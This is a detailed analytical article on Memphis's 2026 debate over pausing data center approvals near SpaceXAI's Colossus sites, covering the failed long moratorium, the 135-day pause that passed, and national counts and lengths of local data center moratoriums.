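There is a decent argument for drafting a temporary measure this broadly. Without a size threshold, developers can't avoid the pause by splitting a project in two or understating its electrical load, and the council doesn't have to define "large" before studying the question. But small operators would also have to wait for rules aimed at a company thousands of times their size. Exempting projects below, say, 1 MW would have spared most of them without affecting SpaceXAI.

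The word "designed" is a strange choice for Memphis. Electrolux's factory was designed for making appliances, and Colossus 2 occupies a former warehouse. A company converting another warehouse could argue that the building was designed for storing goods, though the argument would probably fail because the conversion would need its own plans, which would show what the building was for. Still, the council could have avoided the dispute by defining a data center by its use.

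The ordinance might not have paused a new power plant at an existing data center, even though gas turbines were the main grievance against Colossus 1. Its definition names backup generators, and a turbine that runs around the clock is not a backup, but "supporting infrastructure" is broad enough to include one. However, the definition covers this equipment "together with" a data center, not on its own. Adding turbines to Colossus 1 would therefore have fallen under the pause only if the city treated an addition to an existing data center as a new one.

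Even on the strict reading, the city could have withheld building permits for foundations and fuel lines but perhaps not the air permit, because the county health department had issued the previous one. A power plant built on separate land to serve several customers would fit the definition less well, and the city had no authority over a plant in Mississippi.

The same broad wording might also have paused a project that nearly everyone wanted, SpaceXAI's unfinished wastewater recycling plant. The plant would supply cooling water to Colossus 1, which arguably makes it part of an "associated cooling system". The company was talking about restarting work in early 2027, in the middle of the proposed pause. The pause would not have affected the plant if it already had all its permits, but if it needed a new one, the city might have had to refuse it or decide that the ordinance did not cover the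 plant. Protect Our Aquifer supported the pause while also asking for a completion date for the plant, so it is very unlikely to have intended to block it.

### What would have happened to SpaceXAI's sites

The likely effects on the company's projects, as they stood in August and September 2026, were as follows.

| Project | Would the ordinance have stopped it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
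| Running Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 | No | Operating data centers could continue |
| More computers inside existing buildings | Probably not | Whether the work needed new permits |
| Minihard, the fourth data center | Probably not | Which permits it already held |
| Another building beside Colossus 2 | Probably | Whether it counted as new, and whether the company had filed plans in time |
| A data center elsewhere in Memphis | Yes | Whether the company had filed plans in time |
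| Anything in Southaven, Mississippi | No | The city has no authority there |

The second row could easily have been the biggest. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2's computing equipment to gain almost 600 MW of power supply in early 2027, several times the capacity of an ordinary large data center. A pause on new data centers would have had little effect on any of that equipment going into existing buildings. The work might still have needed electrical permits, and planning staff would have had to decide whether those were among the "other associated infrastructure permits."

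Minihard prompted the ordinance and is the most confusing case. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans $659M expansion at Memphis supercomputer site* reports that the company's March permit application went to the joint city-county planning office. The application was for the address where Baxtel places Minihard.

By late summer, reporters disagreed about how far along the building was. Hardiman wrote on 30 July that SpaceXAI had built it, Wittenberg reported in August that the company was still building it, and Word In Black called it "proposed". Wittenberg's account is probably the safest, since Hardiman was interpreting a post by Musk and the company had applied for the building permit only in March.

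A company putting up a four-story building in a city normally has a building permit, or at least a permit for the early stages. Neither Wittenberg nor Word In Black lists Minihard's permits. If the city had already issued the full building permit, the ordinance would not have revoked it, because a halt on issuing permits does not cancel existing ones. The company might then have needed only minor permits and a certificate of occupancy, and the published part of the ordinance's title does not mention occupancy.

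If the city had issued only a partial permit, the rest of the application would have been stuck in processing. But the company had filed it in March, and under Tennessee's 2025 law, a building permit application that substantially complies with local rules protects the developer from later changes to those rules. So Minihard was probably safe either way. The pause could not have given the council a say in the fourth data center before the company started work, which was what Smiley was most annoyed about missing. Word In Black reported that Swearengen-Washington hoped the city would analyze the project's environmental impact during the pause. The city could have done so, but too late to affect whether the building went up.

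The ordinance would have done more to stop a fifth or sixth building. Minihard's parcel covers 79 acres. A four-story building of 312,000 square feet has a footprint of about two acres if the floors are equal, so there was plenty of room for more buildings, even with cooling equipment and roads. Although the company owned the land, it would still have needed a site plan and a building permit, and the city would not have issued either for a year.

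SpaceXAI would have had one good counterargument, because the ordinance's definition allowed a "campus" to count as a data center. Minihard stands about a quarter of a mile from Colossus 2, by Baxtel's measurement, and the company could say that the two belong to one campus, so another building there would be an expansion of an existing data center. The city would reply that the definition also covers any "building", so every new building is a new data center. I would guess most planners would side with the city, but a sentence about expansions in the ordinance would have settled the question.

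The company also had nine weeks to submit a site plan, because the city could accept plans throughout the period between the first vote on 18 August and the last on 20 October. The company can open a data center in 122 days, so it could probably draw up a site plan in that time.

SpaceXAI could also build in Mississippi. The Daily Memphian's *A data-center moratorium in Memphis won't stop the booming SpaceXAI business* described busy construction less than a mile from the city. On 1 September, the day of the council's second vote, Southaven's aldermen approved the design of another SpaceXAI data center, on land the police had used for training. Charlie Hoots, who cast the only vote against it, told Strebig that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished." According to Harress, Musk announced two more data centers for Southaven in late October.

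### Did twelve months become eighteen?

Every account from August and early September says the pause would have lasted one year, and Wade still referred to a one-year pause at the second vote, on 1 September. Reports of the final vote disagree. CBS News said the council had rejected a one-year pause, as did Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026) two weeks later. Gainor and Reiss said 18 months, as did the news service The Center Square in a report that ran in the West Kentucky Star.

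Eighteen months is more likely to be right, because a reporter could easily have taken "one year" from older coverage, while two newsrooms are unlikely to have arrived at 18 months by accident. On the day of the first vote in August, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy also called for an 18-month pause across Tennessee and four other southeastern states. The Center Square probably did not confuse the two proposals, since it described a crowd that had come to the chamber to support the 18-month version. The council therefore seems to have lengthened the pause after 1 September. A one-year pause with an optional six-month extension would also explain both figures, though none of the four reports describes it that way.

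If the ordinance had taken effect on the night of the final vote, a one-year pause would have lasted until October 2027 and an 18-month pause until April 2028. At Colossus 2, the company took only about eight months to go from clearing land to running its first computers.

The 135-day halt that the council did pass was apparently a separate measure, not a shortened version of the long pause. The Daily Memphian's *How the City Council voted on data centers* refers to two moratorium proposals on the agenda that night.

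## Why did the council reject the long pause and pass a 135-day one?

The long pause failed because the council split 6-6 on 20 October 2026, and a tied vote defeats an ordinance. The same night, the council passed a 135-day pause, 7-5, so at least one member accepted the shorter pause but not the longer one. Two members had already proposed outlines of permanent rules for data centers, so the main question was whether Memphis would stop approving data centers while it wrote the rules, and for how long.

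### The sponsors' case and the Chamber's reply

The measure appeared on a council agenda late in the week before 18 August, according to the Memphis Flyer. On the 18th, Hardiman reported, a committee passed it and added it to that afternoon's full council meeting. The council gave it the first of its three votes that day.

Jana Swearengen-Washington, the council's chair and a sponsor, said a moratorium would give the city "time and a voice". JB Smiley Jr., another sponsor, complained that the companies behind the data centers had left residents and the council out of the conversation, and said the council deserved respect from them. His complaint reflected a practical problem: a company that can build by right doesn't need the council's vote, so it has little reason to explain itself to the council.

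Protect Our Aquifer, a water advocacy group, argued for a full-year pause. It said the 12 months would be used to write rules that "should have existed for over two years", and that the pause was "not a verdict on this industry". The group wanted minimum standards for water sources, air pollution, public notice and community benefits. It also asked the council to give voting seats to experts and to residents who live with the data centers, presumably on the body drafting the standards. Arranging those seats would have taken time, which favors the longer pause.

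The Greater Memphis Chamber asked for a "no" vote. It said a pause would surrender the city's leverage just when its competitive position "has never been stronger". Other communities, in its account, oppose data centers because they lack power, infrastructure, water capacity or a logistical footprint. (The statement lists four things and then says Memphis "has all three".)

xAI's gas turbines and the unfinished recycling plant made it awkward to boast about power and water. The leverage argument is also weak, because a city has leverage over a developer before it approves a project, and Memphis's zoning had given that approval in advance. Word In Black reported that Philip Spinosa, who offered regulation as an alternative to the pause, told a September committee meeting that the city had "not exercised our leverage to benefit the entire community".

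The Chamber had a better argument about speed, which it did not spell out. A company that had Colossus 2 running about eight months after it began clearing the land is unlikely to wait a year for Memphis when it can build in Southaven, a mile or so away. Memphis would then collect no property tax on the new building, while pollution from its power plant could still drift over the state line. Whitehaven residents might be worse off than if the building were in the city under strict conditions. This argument is much stronger against a pause of 12 or 18 months than against one of 135 days.

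The Chamber also promised to make sure any further data centers invested sustainably in the community. Memphis had already relied on goodwill for the water plant.

Mayor Paul Young and SpaceXAI left most of the public argument to others. Neither the Flyer's report on the first vote nor the West Kentucky Star's report on the last quotes the mayor or the company on the pause. Young had earlier defended the company's tax payments, but that doesn't show what he thought of a moratorium.

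### A call for a pause in five states

On the day of the first vote, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, called for an 18-month moratorium on data centers across Tennessee, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Florida. The group wanted those states to set the terms of construction "instead of inheriting costly risks". According to the Flyer, the group said the states should use the pause to examine costs to communities, states and the region, risks to parts of the economy, and how AI companies handle their projects.

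The main weakness of a city's pause is that the developer can build next door. A five-state pause would be much harder to avoid. But the plan would have done little for Memphis because it left out Mississippi, so SpaceXAI could have kept building in Southaven for all 18 months. The proposal also needed five state governments to agree, which is much harder than getting seven votes on a city council.

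### Rules without a pause

Some members had begun to push back by the second vote on 1 September. Hardiman described efforts to find middle ground, in which Spinosa and Jeff Warren each brought an outline of regulations and other members tried procedural maneuvers to delay those items. The moratorium still passed its second vote.

Spinosa compared the AI boom to the space race. His framework would have regulated new data centers more tightly without stopping construction. This approach has an obvious appeal, because Memphis lacked rules and a moratorium doesn't provide any.

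Community organizer Amber Sherman answered that residents had asked for "a very clear data center moratorium" but got a framework instead. She called the committee meeting a "mess" and accused the council of trying to appease businesses and donors, the Memphis Flyer reported. She also asked why members, "especially the white ones", so often disregarded what the community wanted. Spinosa represents a predominantly white district, and SpaceXAI's Memphis sites are in Black neighborhoods.

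Sherman complained about who gets listened to, but the stronger practical objection to Spinosa's approach is timing. If the council had dropped the moratorium in September and spent six months writing regulations, SpaceXAI, which has 79 acres near Colossus 2, could have filed a compliant building permit application in that time and kept the right to build under the old code. Even excellent regulations might not have applied to the next building, which was the one people were worried about.

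The moratorium had the same weakness, but only until it passed.

Opponents also objected that the framework, as Word In Black noted, had no provision to keep data centers out of Black neighborhoods. The outlet reported that Allan Wade, the council's attorney, said adopting such a framework would remove the need for a pause, and developers could then go on building in vulnerable communities. The yearlong moratorium also had no rule on where data centers could go once it ended. A minimum distance from homes might have addressed some of the concern, and the council could have required one with or without a pause.

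Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer was more patient at the same meeting. She praised the council for advancing the ordinance and said the pause would let the city "get these guardrails right". She wanted both the pause and some version of the regulations that Spinosa and Warren were offering. Seen this way, the dispute was about which the council should do first.

### The meeting of 6 October

The council was due to take its final vote on 6 October. The day before, the local news site MLK50 ran a commentary by Scott (2026), *The Memphis data center moratorium is about putting people first, not corporations*, which begins with a visit to a young cousin in the hospital during a heat dome. The anecdote is not evidence about data centers, but it shows that the debate had moved well beyond site plans and permits.

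More than 100 people came to the meeting, according to TMZ's *Elon Musk Data Center Fight Sparks Chaos at Memphis City Council Meeting* (2026). The council put off the vote for two weeks, and the crowd began chanting. Two women fought in the lobby, slapping, punching and pulling hair. Police moved in and the meeting ended early.

According to TMZ, the council had already postponed the vote before the disturbance, and people were angry about the delay. The Memphis Flyer's *Organizers, City Leaders, and Residents React To Delayed Data Center Moratorium Vote* (2026) gave the new date as 20 October. Police cleared the chamber with several other items still waiting, and the council called a second meeting that week to deal with them, according to The Daily Memphian's *Memphis City Council to meet to resume session that ended in protest*.

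Yolanda Cooper-Sutton had been one of the company's most persistent critics on the council since 2024, but that night she argued with the protesters. "I ain't no coward," she reportedly told them, then accused Smiley of repeatedly confusing people. Smiley reportedly said the council should have listened to those who had come. Cooper-Sutton had been working on her own regulatory framework, so members who distrusted SpaceXAI did not all agree that Smiley's ordinance was the right response. This probably made it harder for the sponsors to find seven votes.

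### The tie

Another large crowd came on 20 October to support the long pause. Johnathan Isom, co-founder of the community service group Young Minds United, told the council that supporters wanted the city to have time "to study the risks" and to make sure that communities were not left behind again. He said they were not trying to stop progress.

The council split 6-6 on the long pause. The Memphis City Council's *City Council Meeting Agenda* (2026) from February lists 13 members, but each of the October totals includes only 12 votes, so one member was absent, abstained or had left the council. A 13th vote would have decided whether the long pause passed.

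It would not have changed the result on the short pause, which would have passed 7-6 at worst on the 13-seat council.

The West Kentucky Star's report gives the vote totals but not the names. The three sponsors, Swearengen-Washington, Smiley and Jerri Green, presumably cast half of the votes for the long pause. If everyone who backed the long pause also backed the short one, only one member changed sides. But a supporter of the long pause may have voted against the 135-day one as too weak, in which case at least two opponents of the long pause must have switched to support the short one.

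At least one member rejected the long pause and accepted the short one. Councilwoman Rhonda Logan's remarks suggest one possible reason, though they do not reveal how she voted. "The only thing that we can do is land use," she told colleagues. The sponsors had talked about training programs, hiring commitments and community benefits as well as noise and buffers. If Logan is right, much of that list was outside the council's power, leaving an amendment to the zoning code. A council can plausibly draft one in four and a half months, so a pause of a year or more is harder to justify.

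A member could also have voted for the short pause for less principled reasons. After the scenes two weeks earlier, passing nothing would have been uncomfortable. Janika White had also asked in August whether a pause might invite litigation, and that worry grows with the length of the pause.

### How long was the pause that failed?

News reports differ on how long the proposed pause would have lasted. *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos* (Gainor, 2026), a CNN story published early on the day of the vote, described a pause of up to a year. By that night, Gainor and a colleague were reporting 18 months in CNN's coverage. The Daily Memphian's *City Council votes down data center pause* called it "indefinite".

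| Report | Published | Length of the long pause |
|---|---|---|
| TMZ | 7 October | One year |
| Gainor | Early on 20 October | Up to a year |
| Gainor and Reiss | Night of 20 October | 18 months |
| CBS News | Night of 20 October | One year |
| The Daily Memphian | After the vote | Indefinite |
| West Kentucky Star | 22 October | 18 months |
| Building Design+Construction | 2 November | One year |

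The council most likely lengthened the measure on 20 October, either in committee or during the meeting. Every report until that morning gave its length as one year. CNN changed its figure within a day, with the same reporter on the story, so the change looks more like an update than a mistake.

"Indefinite" is harder to explain, but the Daily Memphian had followed the ordinance closely, so the word is hard to dismiss as a mistake. Perhaps the amended pause was to last until the city adopted regulations, for up to 18 months. That is a guess, but it would fit all three descriptions. Such a pause would also have been somewhat like the open-ended moratorium that Wade had warned against in September.

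If the sponsors did add six months at the last minute, the change may have caused the ordinance to fail. It had passed twice as a one-year pause and then failed by one vote as a longer one. But council members often pass an ordinance on its early votes to keep the discussion going, so the first two results are weak evidence that a one-year version would have passed on the third.

### What the 135-day pause does

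The 135-day measure halts data center approvals while the council reviews zoning and related issues, according to the West Kentucky Star. Johnson (2026) reports in the Memphis Flyer article *Community Members React to Failed Data Center Moratorium Vote* that the council passed it instead of the ordinance that had received a tied vote.

It is unclear whether the short pause stops only the "approval" of projects or also stops the city from accepting and processing applications, as the long pause would have. If it stops only approvals, developers can keep filing, and a developer with a complete application on file could try to claim protection under the state's vesting law before the new rules take effect. If "approval" is a reporter's shorthand for all the steps covered by the long pause, developers can't do this. For anyone planning to build in Memphis, this difference could matter more than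 the number of days.

If the 135-day pause took effect immediately after the 20 October vote, it ends on 4 March 2027. But Memphis ordinances need three votes, and the October reports do not explain how the short measure met that requirement on the night the long one failed. It may have passed earlier readings under another description, or the council may have used a different form of legislation. If 20 October was only the first of its three votes, the pause would have begun later and would end after 4 March.

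The council took nine weeks between its first and last votes on the long pause. At that pace, permanent regulations would need a first vote by 31 December to be finished by 4 March. At the council's fastest pace in this episode, with readings two weeks apart, the first vote could be as late as 4 February. Neither schedule leaves much room for another postponed meeting, and the city shares the Unified Development Code with Shelby County, which presumably has to be consulted about changes.

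If the council misses the date, it will have to extend the pause or let approvals resume under the old code. An extension would presumably need at least seven votes again, and the short pause got exactly seven.

For SpaceXAI, 135 days is slightly longer than Musk said it took to get Colossus 1 running.

### Draft rules in November

Proposed regulations began to appear in writing in November, according to The Daily Memphian's *Proposed Memphis data center regulations start to show up in writing*. Council members and city planners were working on more specific ideas than before for data center regulations and land-use requirements. In the meantime, the council had put several similar and competing proposals on hold.

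Those competing proposals were an obstacle. By the autumn, Spinosa, Warren and Cooper-Sutton each had a framework or were preparing one, and the overlap among them let members agree that something should happen without agreeing on what. Replacing them with a common draft was probably the council's most useful step since August. Planners are also better placed than individual members to say which ideas belong in a zoning code.

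The division into regulations and land-use requirements fits Logan's point. The council can put buffers, noise limits and a public hearing into the zoning code. Warren's ban on data centers that use a lot of water for cooling might need a different legal basis, and hiring commitments would need a contract. The council may well finish the zoning changes before 4 March and leave the rest for later.

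The draft had not become law at the time of that report. The decision that will probably affect future projects most is whether the code still allows data centers by right in industrial districts. If it does, a company that meets the new standards can build without asking the council, and Smiley's original complaint will remain. If the new code requires a hearing and a vote, the council will have gained a power that the moratorium alone could not have provided.

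### Cheyenne and Charlotte

Other councils had rejected pauses earlier in the year. On 26 May, after hours of public comment, the council in Cheyenne, Wyoming, voted down a 12-month moratorium, with only its sponsor, Mark Moody, in favor. KGAB's *Cheyenne City Council Votes Against Data Center Moratorium* reports an 8-1 voice vote. Other accounts give 9-1, possibly because they count the mayor.

Organized labor was prominent in the Cheyenne debate. Marcie Kindred, speaking for the state's AFL-CIO labor federation, objected to a narrative that she said had begun to emerge after a planning commission meeting, with the community on one side and "big-tech billionaires and unions on the other". She said union members live and pay taxes in Cheyenne too, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead For Cheyenne Data Centers As Council Rejects Moratorium* (2026). This objection is more effective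 than the Memphis Chamber's because it comes from residents, which makes it harder to argue that a pause protects the community.

Outside the council, Moody had the support of state representative Daniel Singh, who testified for the moratorium and rejected the idea that the choice was simply for or against data centers or jobs. But on 18 May the council's public services committee had declined to make a recommendation either way, whereas the Memphis committee had endorsed its pause on the first day.

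The city council in Charlotte, North Carolina, came much closer, and then changed its mind. On 27 April, council member Dimple Ajmera asked for a public hearing as a first step toward a possible moratorium. Hoodline's *City Hall Showdown as Mayor Sinks Hearing on Charlotte Data Center Boom* (2026) reports a 5-5 tie, which Mayor Vi Lyles broke by voting against the hearing. Government Technology quoted her as saying, "I just don't feel comfortable talking about something without having some research."

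That reasoning is open to question, since cities usually adopt a moratorium because they have not done the research. Charlotte had no rules specific to data centers and allowed them in several zoning districts without a council decision. Developers could keep using the existing rules while the city studied whether they were adequate. The vote frustrated JD Mazuera Arias, whose district had a pending rezoning request from a telecommunications company planning a data center. That project was a weak argument for a moratorium, though, because the council could have stopped it by refusing the rezoning. Only a pause could stop projects that needed no rezoning.

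Lyles had objected to the order of events, and staff soon gave the council the missing briefings, on 11 May and 1 June, according to the City of Charlotte's timeline. On 8 June, six weeks after the tie, the council adopted a 150-day moratorium running through 5 November, as reported in North Carolina Construction News' *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day moratorium on data centers*. Durham had adopted a shorter pause in May, so a pause was no longer unusual for a large city in the state.

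Council member Victoria Watlington described the purpose in terms Lyles could have used in April: "When we can agree on the facts, then we can talk about good policy," according to The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026). The city set up a task force to prepare recommendations over seven meetings. It did not promise new law, saying only that any legislative process, "if warranted", would include a public hearing and a council vote.

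Charlotte's pause was 15 days longer than the one Memphis adopted in October. Both pauses followed tied votes, but Charlotte had its staff do research before passing one, while Memphis passed its pause on the night of the tie and left most of the drafting for later.

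## How many places have paused data centers, and for how long?

By early August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, as Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026) for E&E News. Most of those places wanted time to write standards and had not adopted an outright ban. The number of places is less clear, because national totals from June to October ranged from 54 to almost 700.

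Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a data center moratorium or ban by 7 October, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), part of a series from the Scripps television group. This is probably the best figure, because the other totals are older or include things that are not pauses.

### Why the totals differ

The figure of 54 comes from *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, released on 29 July. The number probably wasn't the center's own finding, although S&P Global (2026) reported it that way. The report links to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had credited that group with a count of "more than 54" in May.

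The national total of 54 looks low even for May. Late that month, Huron County, Michigan, joined roughly 20 other Michigan communities that had paused data centers, according to News From The States. If the total were right, Michigan alone would account for more than a third of it.

The National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments, found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or a permanent ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The league built its tracker to help officials learn from their peers, which does not require a complete count. Route Fifty also cites a Georgia Tech tracker that lists almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone.

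The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* covers measures dating back to 2023. According to Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, it counts temporary and permanent measures together, and the vast majority are from 2026. The total presumably includes some pauses that have since ended.

The 632 figure needs the most care. GatherGov, a company that sells developers early warning of what local governments are discussing, published it in September under a headline announcing that 632 jurisdictions had "hit pause". Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, gives the breakdown: 270 had adopted a moratorium and 25 had extended one, while 120 had only introduced an ordinance and 232 had only asked staff or lawyers to look into it. More than half of the 632 had therefore not paused anything. (The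 four groups add up to 647, so some places may be in two of them.)

GatherGov used an AI model to sort meeting records into these stages, and some of the classifications are bound to be wrong. The company also benefits if pauses look widespread. But its count of 295 adopted or extended pauses could easily be too low, because the data begin in January 2026 and cover 7,394 cities and 2,332 counties, which leaves out many small towns and townships.

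The largest total comes from FracTracker Alliance, a group that maps energy and data center development. In *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, written for the rural news site The Daily Yonder, Tilton (2026) used the group's spreadsheet and found nearly 700 local measures as of August, 84% of them enacted. Tilton calls them "bans" for short, but the spreadsheet also includes zoning updates and other protective ordinances, so a county that had set a noise limit but never paused data centers could be on the list.

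Bommarito's Moratorium Nation data, from April, separate the stages most clearly. They list 222 measures in 30 states, of which 148 were in force, 24 were pending and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. The data are not limited to data centers, as they also include pauses on solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining.

| Count | Published in 2026 | Total | Includes proposals? | Includes permanent bans? | Includes ended pauses? |
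|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | 222, not all for data centers | Yes, 24 | No | Yes, 50 |
| The Information | June | More than 300 | No | Yes | Probably |
| Good Jobs First, in Tyndall and colleagues | July | 54 | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | August | At least 76 | Yes, and failed attempts | Yes, 3 | Unclear |
| GatherGov, in Adhikari | September | 632 | Yes, 352 | Yes | Listed separately |
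| FracTracker, in Tilton | September | Nearly 700 | Yes, about 16% | Yes | Unclear |
| Denver7 | October | Nearly 500 | No | Yes | Unclear |

Only some of these totals would have included Memphis. By 7 October, its long pause had passed two of three votes. The National League of Cities would count that as an attempt and GatherGov would count it as an introduced ordinance, but Scripps would not count it. Two weeks later, the city had rejected one pause and adopted another, and a tracker with one row per city could record only one of those outcomes.

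The Scripps figure fits reasonably well with the earlier ones. Local governments would have had to adopt around a dozen measures a week for the total to rise from a little over 300 at the end of June to nearly 500 by 7 October. Urbano's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026), a newsletter on local regulation, counted eight new moratoriums in the week of 14 September. A newsletter will miss some, so a dozen a week is plausible. At either pace, the total would have passed 500 before the end of October.

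A later article, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, uses a lower number. Published on 18 October, it reported on an analysis of more than 300 moratoriums by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm was checking whether pauses delayed particular projects, which didn't require a full count, and found that they mostly did not.

Permanent bans make up a small share of every count that lists them separately. The National League of Cities found three, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri. An earlier tally by Morales for Tom's Hardware included four among 69 jurisdictions. Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban in September, according to Urbano.

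Some zoning changes are hard to distinguish from bans, though. In June, San Marcos, Texas, made data centers ineligible in every zoning district. Adhikari calls that a ban, which seems right, but San Marcos is not among the league's three.

Outright rejections are also rare. GatherGov found nine in 2026, including Cheyenne, Little Rock and Tallahassee. The league listed three: Cheyenne; Gardner, Kansas; and a Pulaski County that Route Fifty places in Alaska. Alaska has no counties, so this is almost certainly Pulaski County, Arkansas, which contains Little Rock. The records may undercount rejections, since a council member who can't find the votes will often not introduce the measure.

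### Growth and geography

Moratoriums were rare until recently. Bommarito's monthly chart starts with a handful of pauses on cryptocurrency mining in Washington in 2018, then shows very few until 2023. Adoptions accelerated sharply in 2025 and far more in early 2026.

Other trackers also recorded an increase. One counted eight active state and local efforts to pause or ban data centers in May 2025 and 78 a year later, according to Deseret News (2026). GatherGov found almost no mentions of a "data center moratorium" in local meetings in mid-2025, more than 100 a month in early 2026, and more than 800 a month by the summer. Mentions rose every month through August, which suggests that adoptions had not peaked either. However, mentions are a poor measure of how many places act, because a single contested pause can come up at a dozen meetings.

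Pauses are concentrated in a minority of states. In April, 13 states had more than four-fifths of the measures in Bommarito's data. By September, Georgia had the most jurisdictions in a formal process in GatherGov's count, with 45, followed by North Carolina with 39, Florida with 37, Wisconsin with 36 and New Jersey with 33. Georgia Tech, working separately, counted almost 40 approved pauses in Georgia. That is reassuringly close to GatherGov's 45, which includes places where a pause has only been proposed.

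Local governments in California acted later, passing or proposing at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and late October (Ortiz, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*).

Within states, most pauses are in metropolitan areas. Only 25% of the measures in FracTracker's data were in rural counties, according to Tilton, although developers plan two-thirds of new data centers for rural areas. Tilton suggests as an explanation that metropolitan areas may have had data centers for longer. Rural residents also have fewer local newspapers to report what developers are planning.

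### How long pauses last

Estimates of the typical pause length have risen. In March 2026, the law firm Perkins Coie put the range at 45 days to one year. Bommarito wrote in April that most pauses run 6 to 12 months. By September, Adhikari put most at 6 to 18 months, with 12 months the most common initial term.

As a rough check, the table lists 27 pauses whose starting length is on record, including Memphis. Besides the cities discussed earlier, the lengths come from Adhikari, Tyndall and colleagues, S&P Global and two News From The States articles, the second a roundup of Colorado pauses. The Colorado Municipal League lists Alma, and the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* describes Coweta County. *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (Jeffrey, 2026), by the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, reports the longest pause.

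| Initial length | Where | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Under six months | Commerce, Escondido and Montebello, California (45 days each); Mason, Michigan (90 days); Morgan County, Georgia (120 days); Memphis (135 days); Charlotte (150 days) | 7 |
| Six months | Camden and Coweta counties, Georgia; Bloomington, Normal and Morgan County, Illinois; Boulder County and Monument, Colorado | 7 |
| One year | Denver and Rio Grande County, Colorado; Groton, Connecticut; Hill County, Texas; Imperial County, California | 5 |
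| 18 months | Broomfield and Woodland Park, Colorado; Manitowoc, Wisconsin; Montgomery County, Maryland | 4 |
| Two years or more | Alma, Colorado (two years); Harvey County, Kansas (through 2028); Huron County, Michigan (three years); Lochbuie, Colorado (five years) | 4 |

Twelve of the 27 pauses (44%) last between six months and a year, which is less than half. Sixteen (59%) fall within Adhikari's wider range of 6 to 18 months.

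This is weak evidence against Bommarito, because the sample is small and skewed toward unusual pauses. A township's ordinary six-month pause may not make the news, whereas a mayor can publish an opinion piece about a five-year one. The three 45-day pauses also reflect California law, which lets a city adopt an urgency moratorium for 45 days and then extend it to a total of about two years. Without those three, exactly half of the sample would be in Bommarito's range.

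The claim may also have been correct in April and since become outdated. Huron County adopted its three-year pause in May, and Broomfield and Montgomery County chose 18-month pauses over the summer.

Memphis's proposed 135-day pause is the sixth shortest of the 27. It is also shorter than the 180-day minimum that the AI Now Institute recommends to give residents time to hear about the process and take part. The institute could be expected to favor longer pauses, but its minimum is modest given that the most common term is 12 months. The pause that Memphis rejected was not extreme by national standards. Even an 18-month pause would have been within the usual range, though at the long end.

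### Six months in Jackson, two years in Bristol

Jackson, Mississippi, considered a six-month pause, and Bristol, Tennessee, considered a two-year pause. Either would give a city time to amend its code, but they would affect a developer very differently.

In Jackson, where legal questions delayed the vote, the council would have about 26 weeks to write and pass new rules. If passing them took as long as Memphis took to pass its long pause, the votes would take nine weeks, leaving 17 for research and drafting. That is enough time to define data centers as a separate use, require a public hearing and set a noise limit, but probably not to do an original study of groundwater or the local grid. Jackson has no data centers yet, so its rules would not have to account for existing ones.

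A developer can usually tolerate a six-month pause. Talks with the electric utility take time anyway, and the company can work on engineering and financing in the meantime. If the new rules are reasonable, it may lose very little.

SpaceXAI opened Colossus 2 and expanded it several times over in less than two years. A company working at that speed would not hold a site in Bristol and wait for a two-year pause to end, so the pause would work much like a ban for most of its term, whatever the council intended.

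The argument for a two-year pause is that a small city has few planners and may want to learn from what its state or its neighbors do before it writes its own rules. But Bristol, Tennessee, has the same problem as Memphis, and more severely, because the state line runs down the middle of its main street. A Tennessee ordinance has no force on the other side, in Bristol, Virginia.

### How often councils extend them

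A pause can last longer than its initial term because councils can renew it. By early September, 295 jurisdictions in GatherGov's data had adopted a moratorium, and 25 of them (about one in twelve) had extended one during 2026.

The true extension rate is almost certainly higher, because many of the 295 had adopted pauses only that spring or summer and had not yet had to consider extending them. A better comparison is with the pauses that had ended. GatherGov found five repeals and three expirations, so councils had extended 25 of the 33 pauses that had been extended or had ended, or about three-quarters. This figure is probably too high, because GatherGov works from meeting records, and a council can let a moratorium lapse without voting on it or even mentioning it.

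Larimer County, Colorado, has extended its pause twice. In February 2026 the commissioners moved the end date to 25 August, and in July they moved it again, to 25 February 2027. The county says it needs the time to write land use regulations. Nobody had applied to build a data center on a specific site there, so the delay has had little effect on developers and nobody is pressing the county to finish.

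DeKalb County, Georgia, began its pause in 2025 and has extended it through March 2027. According to Adhikari, the county must review a study before lifting the pause. Augusta, also in Georgia, extended its pause by "not less than 90 days", a minimum with no maximum. Adhikari adds that extensions increasingly appear on consent agendas, which list routine items that a council passes together without debate. He argues that a pause is gradually becoming a ban if its study is never finished.

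That is sometimes true, but slow planning departments are a simpler explanation for a first extension. A second or third is more suspicious. Some places do move from a pause to regulation. Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse after passing regulations, and Logan County, Colorado, moved to adopt permanent rules so it could lift its own.

Short pauses are especially likely to need extending. If a council started with 135 days, as Memphis did, and extended the pause twice by the same amount, the total would be 405 days, slightly longer than the one-year version.

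### New York, Maine and Congress

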